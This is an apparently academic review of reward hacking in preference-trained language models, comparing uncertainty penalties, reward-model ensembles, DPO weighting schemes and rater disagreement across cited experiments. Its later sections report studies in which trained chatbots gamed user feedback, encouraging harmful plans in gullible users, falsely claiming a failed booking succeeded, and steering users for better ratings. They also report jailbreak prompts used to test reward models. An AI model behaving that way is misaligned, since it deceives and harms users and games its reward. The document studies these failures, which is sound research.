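The tests of SignCert-PO used summaries of Reddit posts and AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model labeled the training pairs and judged the final policies. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to one written by a person. BSPO modifies reward model training to keep the policy close to familiar responses.

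| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO, three smaller models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
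| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six columns, but with Qwen 1.5B on summaries it was no better than plain Dr. GRPO. Its lead was large with the smallest model and small with Qwen 3B in both tasks, and several of the competing results come from a single training run. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose every method's settings, which a developer with only the proxy could not do. UWO scored below Dr. GRPO in all four summary columns, though its ensemble members were smaller than the single model the other methods used.

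On the summaries with Pythia 1B, plain Dr. GRPO eventually led the policy to produce responses that the reward model judged correctly little more than half the time. Under SignCert-PO, the reward model's accuracy stayed at about 60%. SignCert-PO still needed the drift penalty. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, but at 0.005 and 0.01 SignCert-PO did better. It helped most when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 pairs and less as the data grew, as expected of a method aimed at model uncertainty.

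The radius measures model uncertainty, not rater disagreement, and the experiments included no disagreement among people. A request that split raters six to four would get a small radius if the reward model gave A and B similar scores. But Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often give large score gaps to pairs that sharply divide raters, and SignCert-PO would treat many of those gaps as reliable.

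### Weighting pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on labeled pairs and skips the separate reward model. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, set out the derivation, which begins by solving the optimum of policy training for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels from the gap between two rewards just as a constant penalty does. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for a pair in which A won:

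−log logistic(β · D),

where D is how far training has moved the log-odds of A over B from their value under the reference policy.

DPO amplifies a split vote to the same degree. If the developer keeps all ten votes, the loss is lowest at β · D = 0.405, which at β = 0.1 again leads to the full answer 98% of the time, and a weight on this pair's loss does not move that minimum. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss has no minimum and D keeps growing, so a weight affects how fast it grows. Taken alone, a pair with a weight of 0.2 needs five times as many steps to reach the same D. Weighting contested pairs therefore has the most effect when the developer has reduced the votes to one label and stops training early.

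Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that DPO usually treats pairs with high disagreement like unanimous ones. Their reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), presented at ICML, first infers a true label for each pair and estimates each rater's reliability. It then adjusts the training objective so that pairs with a strong consensus count more.

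For the first step, Huang and colleagues build on a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. The method starts with provisional labels, estimates how often each rater is right, recalculates the labels with more weight on accurate raters, and repeats. Suppose ten raters vote six to four for A. If all ten are right 70% of the time and err independently, the odds that A is correct are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1. If the six who chose A are right only 60% of the time and the other four 80%, the odds are about 22 to 1 for B.

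RGPO takes its signal directly from rater disagreement, which neither UARM nor SignCert-PO measures separately. But its first step assumes that each pair has a correct answer and that a rater who departs from it has made an error, so a rater who consistently reads a clause of the specification differently from most colleagues would look unreliable. The inferred label can also be more one-sided than the votes, as the 5.4-to-1 odds show, and only the second step then limits how strongly the pair influences the policy. Huang and colleagues report better results than widely used methods on alignment benchmarks, but a benchmark average mixes the effect of cleaner labels on all requests with any change on the contested ones.

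He and colleagues change β for each pair instead of weighting its loss. Three language models, each queried with three prompt wordings, rate how large the difference between the two responses is and how confident they are in it. The product of the two ratings sets a β between 0.03 and 0.3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses, the best version of this scheme beat ordinary DPO with a tuned β on two of four models, by 1.07 and 0.10 percentage points, and did worse on the other two.

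An appendix gives another proposed rule for disagreement, but no test of it. If one annotator's ratings vary between prompts by a typical amount u, the developer multiplies that annotator's rating by e^(−λu) or by 1/(1 + λu), which lowers β. Ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a median of 0.5 and a typical deviation of 0.3. With λ = 5, multiplying by e^(−λu) reduces the median rating from 0.5 to 0.11 and β from 0.165 to 0.06. Here u measures one AI annotator's sensitivity to wording, not disagreement among raters or a reward model's uncertainty.

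Lowering β weakens the first updates but also lets the policy move further from the reference policy. At the start of training D is zero and the push on a pair is β/2, so the rule cuts the first updates to about a third of their size. But if training continued to the optimum on a six-to-four vote with an even reference policy, the full answer's share would be 92% at β = 0.165 and 99.9% at β = 0.06. Unless training stopped early, the rule would thus make the policy more one-sided on the contested pairs, where it is meant to weaken training. To match the effect of down-weighting rewards in reinforcement learning, a developer would have to raise β for a contested pair, and could lower the weight on its loss to offset the stronger first updates.

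## Does optimization concentrate reward hacking on contested requests?

Lowering the reward on contested requests makes the most sense if those are the requests where policies exploit the reward model. The claim that optimization concentrates reward hacking there can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it says | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Training turns a split vote into nearly uniform behavior. | The policy gives the majority's response far more often than raters chose it, while new raters still split as before. |
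| Overrating | The policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates, and more so on contested requests. | Raters approve of the new responses less often than the reward model predicts, and the shortfall is larger on contested requests. |
| Steering | In long conversations or agent tasks, the policy brings about situations in which raters would disagree. | From the same opening requests, the trained policy reaches such situations more often than the reference policy does. |

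The six-to-four calculation supports the amplification claim, but amplification alone is not reward hacking. Nearly uniform behavior on a contested request therefore does not show that the policy is exploiting errors.

### How selection favors overrated responses

The overrating claim rests on a statistical argument. If a reward model scores ten equally good responses with normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest-scoring response is the one with the largest error, which averages 1.54σ. The reward model therefore overrates the winner on average, even though it doesn't overrate responses in general. If errors are twice as large on contested requests, the overrating doubles too.

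Real responses also differ in quality, so a high score reflects both quality and error. The table shows the average result of picking the highest-scoring of ten responses whose quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score above the average | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
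| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

The noisiest scores produce the largest apparent gain and the smallest real gain. Quality still improves in every row, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' calculation for random noise.

Policy training behaves similarly. If quality and error are independent and normal, with standard deviations τ and σ, the optimal policy raises average quality by τ²/β and average error by σ²/β. Increasing σ from 0.5 to 2 therefore multiplies the average error by 16. If τ = 1, it also quadruples the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is (τ² + σ²)/(2β²) at the optimum. Using a single β for all requests thus lets the policy move furthest where the scores are noisiest. If those are the contested requests, hacking would concentrate there.

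The argument does not require normal errors. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that the winner among K candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v · ln K), where v limits the spread of the errors, plus any error common to all responses to the request. For ten candidates with normal errors, the bound is 2.15σ and the exact average is 1.54σ. The size of the errors matters more than the amount of search. Going from ten candidates to a thousand raises the exact average to 3.24σ, about the same effect as doubling σ. Afrin and Shihab warn that the bound may not cover policy training, where the errors can change as the policy adapts to the scores.

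*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) illustrates the risk with an option whose estimated reward is high but unreliable. In its simulation, a policy chosen without regard to variance has a 39% chance of doing worse than the initial policy, compared with 0.15% for one that takes variance into account.

### Rater disagreement is not reward model error

The selection argument supports the overrating claim only if the reward model makes larger errors where raters disagree. On the six-to-four request, a reward model that predicts a 60% vote for the full answer makes no error. A limited number of votes causes errors, but for a given number of votes, the error in the score gap is smallest on evenly split items.

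Contested requests could still have larger errors for other reasons. They may be rare in the training data, or they may be hard to learn because small changes in wording can change the verdict. Banerjee and colleagues found that ensemble members' scores varied most on safety responses, but their data did not show whether raters disagreed about those responses.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to separate disagreement from error. The reference policy gives a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a poor one 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score, which lifts the poor answer above the other two. If the spurious score is 1 for the poor answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and training has these effects:

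| KL coefficient β | Good answer | Fair answer | Poor answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate optimization improves the policy, but strong optimization ruins it. If acceptability is the share of raters who accept an answer, the fair answer and the poor one are equally contested, because 60–40 and 40–60 are the same split. Yet training nearly eliminates the fair answer and, at small β, makes the poor one dominant. Their outcomes differ because of the spurious score, which the amount of disagreement doesn't predict.

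Disagreement among reward models can also point the wrong way. Afrin and Shihab divide each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part specific to that model. Averaging J models, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, leaves

variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J),

average disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

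If five models with σ = 1 have uncorrelated errors, their disagreement is 0.8 and their averaged error has a variance of 0.2. If the correlation is 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 and the variance rises to 0.92. When a developer picks whichever of ten equally good responses has the highest average score, the winner is overrated by an average of 0.69 when disagreement is high and 1.48 when it is low.

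The models' scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the models share. If a response's true quality were one point lower and every model's error one point higher, the scores would not change. Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new labels from people.

### When there may be no single standard

Whether a reward model overrates a response depends on the standard used to judge the response. On a contested item, the majority's verdict, the intentions of the specification's drafters and the view of a larger group of raters may differ, so a response that is overrated relative to one standard may be rated correctly relative to another.

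*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard can matter. The study asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge responses to prompts about cultural, religious and other value-laden matters. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts, marking each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. Counting only the most accepted response to each prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C. But majorities accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. If training moves a policy from B to A on a prompt where majorities accept both, it amplifies a preference without making the response unacceptable.

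The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each verdict had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. The case that several responses were valid therefore depends on the participants' written reasons, which Chua and colleagues say reflect coherent local, practical or cultural viewpoints. The study did not train a model, so it does not show how optimization would affect these responses.

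Rater disagreement about compliance also distorts measurements of reward model error. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the quality labels cannot be distinguished from an error shared by every reward model. A single rater's verdict is noisier on a contested request than on an agreed one. A researcher who checks the reward model against one verdict per response will therefore find larger errors on contested requests, even if the model is equally accurate on both kinds.

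### Where reward models disagreed and where the hacks were

The most detailed evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who studied both disagreement between reward models and the hacks that policies learned. They used T5 language models at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At each size, they pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding anything the articles don't support.

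Their results fit the selection argument well. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points higher on average than a random summary. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the same winners only 1.68 points higher, or 76% of that gain. The share was also 76% when the model chose between two summaries, and independent random errors would produce a constant share like this. About a quarter of each gain was therefore specific to the model making the choice and others with its pretraining seed. The real improvement may have been even smaller than the remaining 76%, because all the models learned from the same human labels and could share errors.

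Averaging five reward models reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues had a single reward model or an ensemble pick the best of 64 summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred that summary to one from the starting policy. This win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did not help here, giving 87.2% and 89.5% for the two ensembles. These results involve no policy training.

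Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for Reddit summaries after the policy was trained against the smallest reward models. Both ensembles average their members' scores.

| KL coefficient β | Single reward model | Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
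| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

All three columns fall sharply at the smallest β, although the ensemble with different pretraining seeds falls the least. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the larger model's scores kept rising as β fell, but that model was trained on the same preference data. Win rates judged by PaLM-2, a language model not trained on that data, declined as the policies drifted further.

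During training on the Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues also sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as training continued. Agreement fell most when the drift penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. This is the best support for the overrating claim, because it shows a policy moving toward responses that reward models disagree about.

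However, every ensemble member rewarded the most visible hacks. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After training, the share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. Raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries, but training magnified that preference far beyond anything in the data.

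In the news task, the reward measured only whether the article supported the summary. Policies learned to score well by writing shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and ensembles helped little because all the reward models gave such summaries higher scores. Of the three tasks, this one is the most like checking compliance with a written rule.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, where small differences in training change how a response is judged. Far from the data, they can all extend the same mistaken pattern, such as "longer is better". Borderline compliance requests probably lie nearer to the boundary, so an ensemble may be better at detecting errors on those requests than at detecting a habit of writing lists that affects every kind of request.

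The experiments measured disagreement between models and collected no new labels from people. Raters might well disagree about responses that every model rewarded, since length and format were among the most common causes of disagreement in the preference data that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied.

### What surveys and newer experiments add

Two recent surveys describe how optimization magnifies reward model errors. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over its training comparisons and still lead the policy to responses it overrates. Its accuracy matters on the responses that optimization selects, which may have been rare or absent in the training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect "optimization amplification" and treats it as one of three causes of reward hacking. The other two are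 the loss of information when complex human values are reduced to a single score, and the tendency of policies and evaluators to adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots.

Both accounts place the danger where training data are thin, which is not the same as where raters disagreed. Wang and colleagues even name features that raters consistently approved of, such as an authoritative tone or formatting, as typical targets. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that the underlying studies use different tasks, evaluators and measures, so together they support common mechanisms but not one law that covers all cases.

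Reward hacking has also exploited features that users liked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on a signal derived from users' "Love" reactions, which users had often given to messages with affectionate farewells. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the signal had a moderate weight and to 2.8% when it had a large one. With the large weight, some responses repeated the word over and over. The overall rates do not show whether particular kinds of users received most of these responses.

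*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank over repeated rounds of reward modeling and policy training, as the reward models came closer to the simulated gold model used as the true standard. Improvements began to level off after three rounds. Because the standard was simulated, the experiment shows only that fresh labels help against model uncertainty. They might help less where raters remain divided.

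*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the example closest to borderline refusals. It lists excessive caution among the errors that its method reduces on general and safety-related requests. But it illustrates this error with individual responses, which cannot show whether excessive caution is more common on requests where raters disagree.

A search found no experiment that measures reward hacking separately on contested and uncontested compliance items. For instance, tests of jailbreak prompts on reward models trained with conflicting labels measure how those models score responses rather than reward hacking.

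### Hacking aimed at a few users

The closest experiment distinguishes between types of users instead of types of requests. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as using drugs. Only "gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Each user's background hinted at their type by describing them as either gullible and dependent on the chatbot, or independent.

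Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while it behaved appropriately with everyone else. Such behavior would be hard to see in an average over all users, because even if the model gave harmful encouragement to every gameable user and nobody else, the overall rate would be only 2%. In the wider set of experiments, Williams and colleagues found that manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

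These results show that optimization can concentrate hacking on a small part of the data, but they support the overrating claim only indirectly. Although the two kinds of users would have given the same encouragement opposite ratings, the conversation indicated which kind was present, so the policy never had to please both. Compliance labels usually come from raters the policy cannot identify, so it cannot tailor a response to the most lenient one unless the topic or wording of a request predicts who will judge it.

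### Steering in longer conversations

In single-turn training, the developer chooses the requests, so the policy cannot make contested ones more common. In longer conversations, its early replies influence what happens later. Williams and colleagues tested two-turn conversations in which users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience at first and tended to rate the chatbot higher. The trained model left out the harmful consequences and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. In another setting, a booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of booking.

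The trained policies thus steered users, changing their actions and beliefs to obtain better ratings. But the reward came from users' satisfaction, and the experiment did not measure whether raters would disagree about the resulting situations. Williams and colleagues call the setup with harmful actions unrealistic, although they suggest a model might learn to pick out the users most likely to respond that way.

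A known ambiguity in reward models is another reason to expect steering. Adding a constant to all the scores for one request doesn't change the predicted votes, and the constant cancels in single-turn training. It can matter if the reward model scores every reply in light of the conversation so far and training adds up the scores. Suppose two possible replies score 1.4 and 1.0 in one conversation, and 0.4 and 0.0 in another. The predicted votes are the same in both conversations, but the policy gains an extra point by steering toward the first. This argument doesn't link the constant to rater disagreement, so the policy could just as well steer away from contested situations.

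### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers could make a first attempt with existing data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* used MultiPref, which identifies each rater. But only around 200 MultiPref pairs involve a dispute over whether to comply, and those raters had no behavior specification to apply. A test of compliance therefore needs new labels.

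One design would use 500 contested requests and 500 agreed ones, matched for topic, length and the number of similar examples in the training data. Ten people who know the specification would judge whether several responses to each request comply, and the reward model would learn to predict the share who say yes. Researchers would then train a policy against this reward model. A second panel would judge responses from before and after training without knowing which was which. The separate panel matters because requests that split one small group evenly will often split another less evenly.

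The key measure is the shortfall, which is the reward model's predicted approval minus the second panel's actual approval. If predicted approval on contested requests rises from 60% to 80% while actual approval falls from 60% to 55%, the shortfall grows from zero to 25 percentage points. Growth of only 10 points on agreed requests would then support the overrating claim. If predicted and actual approval stay equal while the policy's responses become more uniform, training has only amplified the majority view. Researchers should also compare the two groups of requests at equal KL divergence, since the shortfall could be larger on contested requests because the policy moved further on them.

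With ten raters and two responses per request, the second panel would make 20,000 judgments. If the change in the shortfall has a standard deviation of 35 points across requests, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 15-point difference in the example would be easy to detect, but a 5-point difference would be barely detectable.

Matching cannot remove every difference between contested and agreed requests, so a larger shortfall might still reflect difficulty rather than disagreement. To separate the two, the specification's drafters could rule on a random half of the contested requests before the first panel labels them. If the shortfall then grows less on those requests than on the other half, disagreement was part of the cause. To test the steering claim, researchers would run conversations from the same opening requests with both the reference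 policy and the trained one, and ask raters to judge possible next replies at fixed points. They would also train a second policy to the same KL divergence, but with no reward in contested situations. Comparing the two trained policies would show whether any increase in disagreement came from pursuing those rewards or from long conversations becoming ambiguous on their own.

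## Do uncertainty penalties keep the policy from exploiting contested requests?

An uncertainty penalty could be worth using if it stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors on contested requests, even if hacking is no worse on those requests than elsewhere. The experiments with the most realistic conflicts between labels tested reward models but did not train a policy. The experiments that trained a policy used pooled labels, random label errors or simulated annotators.

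### One reward model, two standards

The closest study to the problem of conflicting compliance labels is from 2023. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then tested whether it favored harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

The researchers started from HH-RLHF, where raters had judged each comparison by one of two standards, helpfulness or harmlessness. At first the reward model could infer the standard from the request, because most requests in the helpfulness half were harmless and most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as the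 original project's researchers had.

The relabeled data resemble a specification with two readings, because similar requests receive opposite verdicts and the reward model has no information about which reading produced them. Each comparison still had only one label, so the conflict was between similar comparisons. The unsuccessful first attempt shows that if the topic of a request predicts how raters will read a rule, a reward model can learn to match their readings, which leaves little disagreement for a penalty to act on.

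The test used 187 jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, one model (ChatGPT or Claude) had given a safe response and the other a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons on which the reward model gave the higher score to the response raters judged more helpful. All the reward models started from Llama-2-7B.

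| Labels | Reward model and score | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and variance, scored by the 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
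| Both | Categorical, scored by the 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the standard model's failures by proving that a reward model trained on conflicting labels ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the alternatives. A useful but harmful answer wins most comparisons on helpfulness and loses most on harmlessness, while a refusal does the reverse. Both can win about half overall, so small differences decide which one ranks higher.

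The 0.01 quantile is the score that a response should exceed in all but 1% of cases. For a normal distribution, it equals μ − 2.33σ. Suppose the harmful answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the refusal has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer ranks higher by mean, but the refusal ranks higher by quantile (−0.56 versus −1.33) because its standard deviation is smaller. The researchers found this pattern for a prompt requesting an encyclopedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign, where the harmful response had the higher mean but also the larger variance.

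Both distributional models did better than the standard model when scored by the quantile but worse when scored by their means, so predicting a spread did not help by itself. The standard model chose the harmful response on 47 prompts, compared with 38 for the mean-and-variance model and 25 for the categorical model when both used the quantile. If the rates came from independent samples, chance could easily produce the mean-and-variance model's improvement of 9 prompts, but the categorical model's improvement of 22 would be unlikely. Chance could also explain why the mean-scored models did worse, with 57 and 60 prompts.

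Helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. The quantile did not cause that loss for the categorical model, whose accuracy was 66.2% with either score. Still, the 0.01 quantile is an extreme choice. In the categorical model, a 1% chance of the lowest score is enough to give a response that score, so a reading held by one rater in a hundred could determine the response's score.

The experiment did not train a policy, and ChatGPT and Claude wrote the test responses without trying to raise the quantile. This is an important gap because training against the quantile would push a policy toward responses that score high on it, including harmful ones whose spread the reward model underestimates. For a normal distribution, underestimating σ by 0.1 adds 0.23 to the reward, more than twice as much as overestimating the mean by 0.1.

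### Members that disagree for the right reason

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) repeated the jailbreak test with large sets of reward models. Those in each set shared one fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and differed only in the final layer. The researchers compared two ways of choosing those layers.

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx) samples final layers for the reward model according to how well each fits all the labels under the Bradley-Terry formula. The sampled layers therefore all tend to fit the pooled labels, as the members of an ordinary ensemble do.

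Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL) treats every label as a separate objective. It starts with random candidates and puts the labels in random order. At each label, it discards the candidates that rank the pair incorrectly, unless all of them do. The process ends when one candidate remains or the labels run out. POPL repeats this with new random orders to fill a pool of candidates, then makes small random changes to them and starts again.

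Applying the labels in random order preserves reward models that reflect conflicting judgments. Suppose one label favors answering a borderline medical question and another favors refusing a nearly identical one. If the first label comes earlier, the surviving candidates favor answering, and the second label cannot remove them all. If the second label comes earlier, the surviving candidates favor refusing. The final set therefore contains reward models with different priorities, whereas the B-REx set contains many versions of one compromise.

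| Set of reward models | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-REx | Mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| B-REx | 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL | Mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL | 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

With B-REx, scoring cautiously by the 10th percentile corrected only one of 187 prompts and reduced helpfulness accuracy to chance. This would be expected if the spread among the members reflects limited data rather than the conflict between standards. However, this is a single comparison, and a poor sample of final layers could also explain the result.

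POPL with the 10th percentile chose the harmful response on 28 prompts, and the categorical model with its quantile did so on 25, a difference too small to rank them. Most of POPL's improvement came without the cautious percentile, since using the plain mean already lowered the rate of harmful choices to 17.6%. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute the difference from B-REx to the Bradley-Terry formula, which they argue works badly when preferences conflict.

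POPL handles careless labels poorly. Its proof that the best policy for each group of raters is Pareto-optimal (roughly, that no other policy satisfies all the same labels and more) assumes labels without noise. A misclick that comes first in the random order removes candidates just as a deliberate disagreement does. POPL does not need a record of who gave each label, so it is practical for existing datasets, but without that record it cannot distinguish a consistent minority from scattered mistakes.

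The paper trained policies in a gridworld and a simulated robotics benchmark, with two artificial groups of annotators who preferred different doors or different speeds. Those tests measured whether the method could find a suitable policy for each group. They did not penalize disagreement, and the language-model test used only reward models.

### Penalties during policy training

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, provided the main early evidence that penalties help when a policy trains against an ensemble. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large gold reward model in place of human judgment. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The policy wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and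 the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among raters.

Each ensemble usually had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers compared optimizing against a single reward model with optimizing against the ensemble's mean score, its minimum score (WCO), or its mean score minus a variance penalty (UWO).

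With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, all three ensemble rules (the mean, worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO)) improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when some labels were flipped. The mean led to overoptimization when some labels were flipped, but WCO and UWO showed none in either case.

PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Four or five ensemble members gave most of the benefit, and many values of λ worked.

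A simple calculation shows why a variance penalty helps against errors that only some members make. Suppose a response has a feature that m of five members overrate by an amount e, while the others score it correctly. The mean rises by em/5 and the variance by e² · (m/5)(1 − m/5). UWO therefore changes the reward by

e · m/5 − λe² · (m/5)(1 − m/5).

The penalty grows with the square of the error, so beyond some point a larger error gains the policy less. The table shows the policy's largest possible gain when λ = 0.5.

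| Members that share the error | Largest gain under the mean | Largest gain under UWO | Largest gain under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | No limit | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | No limit | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | No limit | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | No limit | 2 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

At λ = 0.1, the limits under UWO are five times as high. The last row covers habits such as writing in lists. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every member of an ensemble rewarded these habits.

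Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between ensemble members during PPO. When the policy was trained on the members' mean reward, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with flipped labels. Under UWO with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20% with flipped labels. The penalty therefore kept the policy away from responses that the members scored differently. The higher gold scores are independent evidence of success, but the low variance is not, because UWO rewards it directly.

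### Random errors are not disagreement

Flipping 25% of the labels is a harsh test of robustness to noise. Two raters who each make independent errors a quarter of the time agree on 62.5% of comparisons, near the bottom of the 60–75% range that Coste and colleagues cite for human annotators. But the labels are flipped at the same rate for all requests, so the experiment has no contested requests to compare with agreed ones.

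Random flips also leave the correct answer in the majority for every kind of request. A reward model combines evidence from similar requests, so with enough data it can learn the correct answer despite the errors. Rater disagreement about a specification may instead cluster on certain clauses. Suppose 40% of requests concern an ambiguous rule, and 60% of raters read it differently from its drafters. If only 1.7% of labels on the remaining requests contradict the drafters, the overall rate of contradicting labels is again 25%. The table shows how often a majority of the labels would match the drafters' verdict.

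| Labels on similar requests | Random errors, 25% on every request | Clustered disagreement, 60% on the ambiguous rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 27% |
| 99 | almost 100% | 2% |

More labels correct random errors, but they also make the majority's reading of the ambiguous rule look more certain, because with many labels all members of an ensemble would learn that reading and their scores would differ less. Coste and colleagues' results therefore support penalties against noise that more data would average out, but they do not show what a penalty does when raters consistently read a rule in different ways.

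In a newer experiment, *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained reward models on human preferences from AlpacaFarm and ran PPO on small language models. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, they compared their own method with ensembles of four reward models, whose scores were combined using the mean, the minimum or UWO. Their method copies parts of one fine-tuned language model into eight "experts", trains them together on the preference data, then averages their weights to form a single reward model. A 13-billion-parameter reward model scored the policies.

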